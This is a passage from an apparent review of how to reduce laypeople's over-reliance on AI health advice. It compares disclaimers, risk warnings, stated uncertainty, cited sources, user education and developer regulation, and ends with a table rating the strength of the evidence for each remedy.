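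The evidence on short lessons is limited. The risk cards, in effect a brief lesson on AI's weaknesses, lowered trust without making people surer when to rely on AI. People who did better on a two-question test of AI knowledge did feel surer after reading the cards, though, while people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking felt less sure. Zhou and colleagues also cite research in which tutorials on machine learning reduced over-reliance, though the effects varied between tasks and users.

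General education and effort aren't enough to help users notice wrong answers either. Everyone in the experiment on uncertainty displays had a degree, yet they accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right.

None of these experiments taught people what to type. A lesson could simply teach people to ask "What would make this more serious?" before acting on any advice. Researchers could test it on a small budget by teaching it to half of a group and seeing who spotted the danger in a set of written cases. They would need to retest everyone a few months later, because the woman would have to remember the question when she felt sure she had a cramp.

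The opposing view puts the burden on developers. The BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor dietitian or therapist* (2025) points out that cars undergo crash tests and regulators monitor medicines for side effects, and asks why AI that gives health advice has no equivalent. It cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which 88 per cent of people in the UK said the government should halt unsafe AI products. Denecke and Gabarron likewise conclude that safe design can't depend on users' vigilance alone.

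The evidence favours changing the product over teaching users for errors of omission, because vigilance helps little when users don't know what is missing. Product changes also reach people who would never take a lesson. Teaching is more promising for the things only users control, such as which facts they share and whether they ask another question.

### The remedies compared

The best evidence for any remedy would be a trial in which it helped laypeople make safer decisions about their own health. None of the studies above provides such evidence, so the ratings below are relative.

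| Remedy | Step it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Judging the answer | Weak: mixed results in one survey |
| Detailed risk warnings | Judging the answer | Moderate that they lower trust; no test of decisions |
| Stated uncertainty | Judging the answer | Moderate for plain wording such as "I'm not sure"; detailed displays didn't improve accuracy |
| Cited sources | Judging the answer | Moderate: a modest benefit in one experiment, but most people never opened them |
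| Highlighted contradictions | Judging the answer | Weak: three questions with accidental contradictions |
| Pause or task | Judging and acting | Weak for health: some support from other kinds of decision |
| Second model's check | The final answer, and judging it | Indirect: chatbots often fail on different questions |
| Handover to a person | Acting | Indirect: one large trial, with no measure of health |
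| Answers with stated conditions | Supplying details, and judging the answer | A good argument, but no direct evidence from these studies |
| Prompts modelled on human decisions | The final answer | Moderate for the accuracy of older models; no test with users |
| User education | Supplying details, following up and judging | Weak: short lessons changed trust more clearly than skill |
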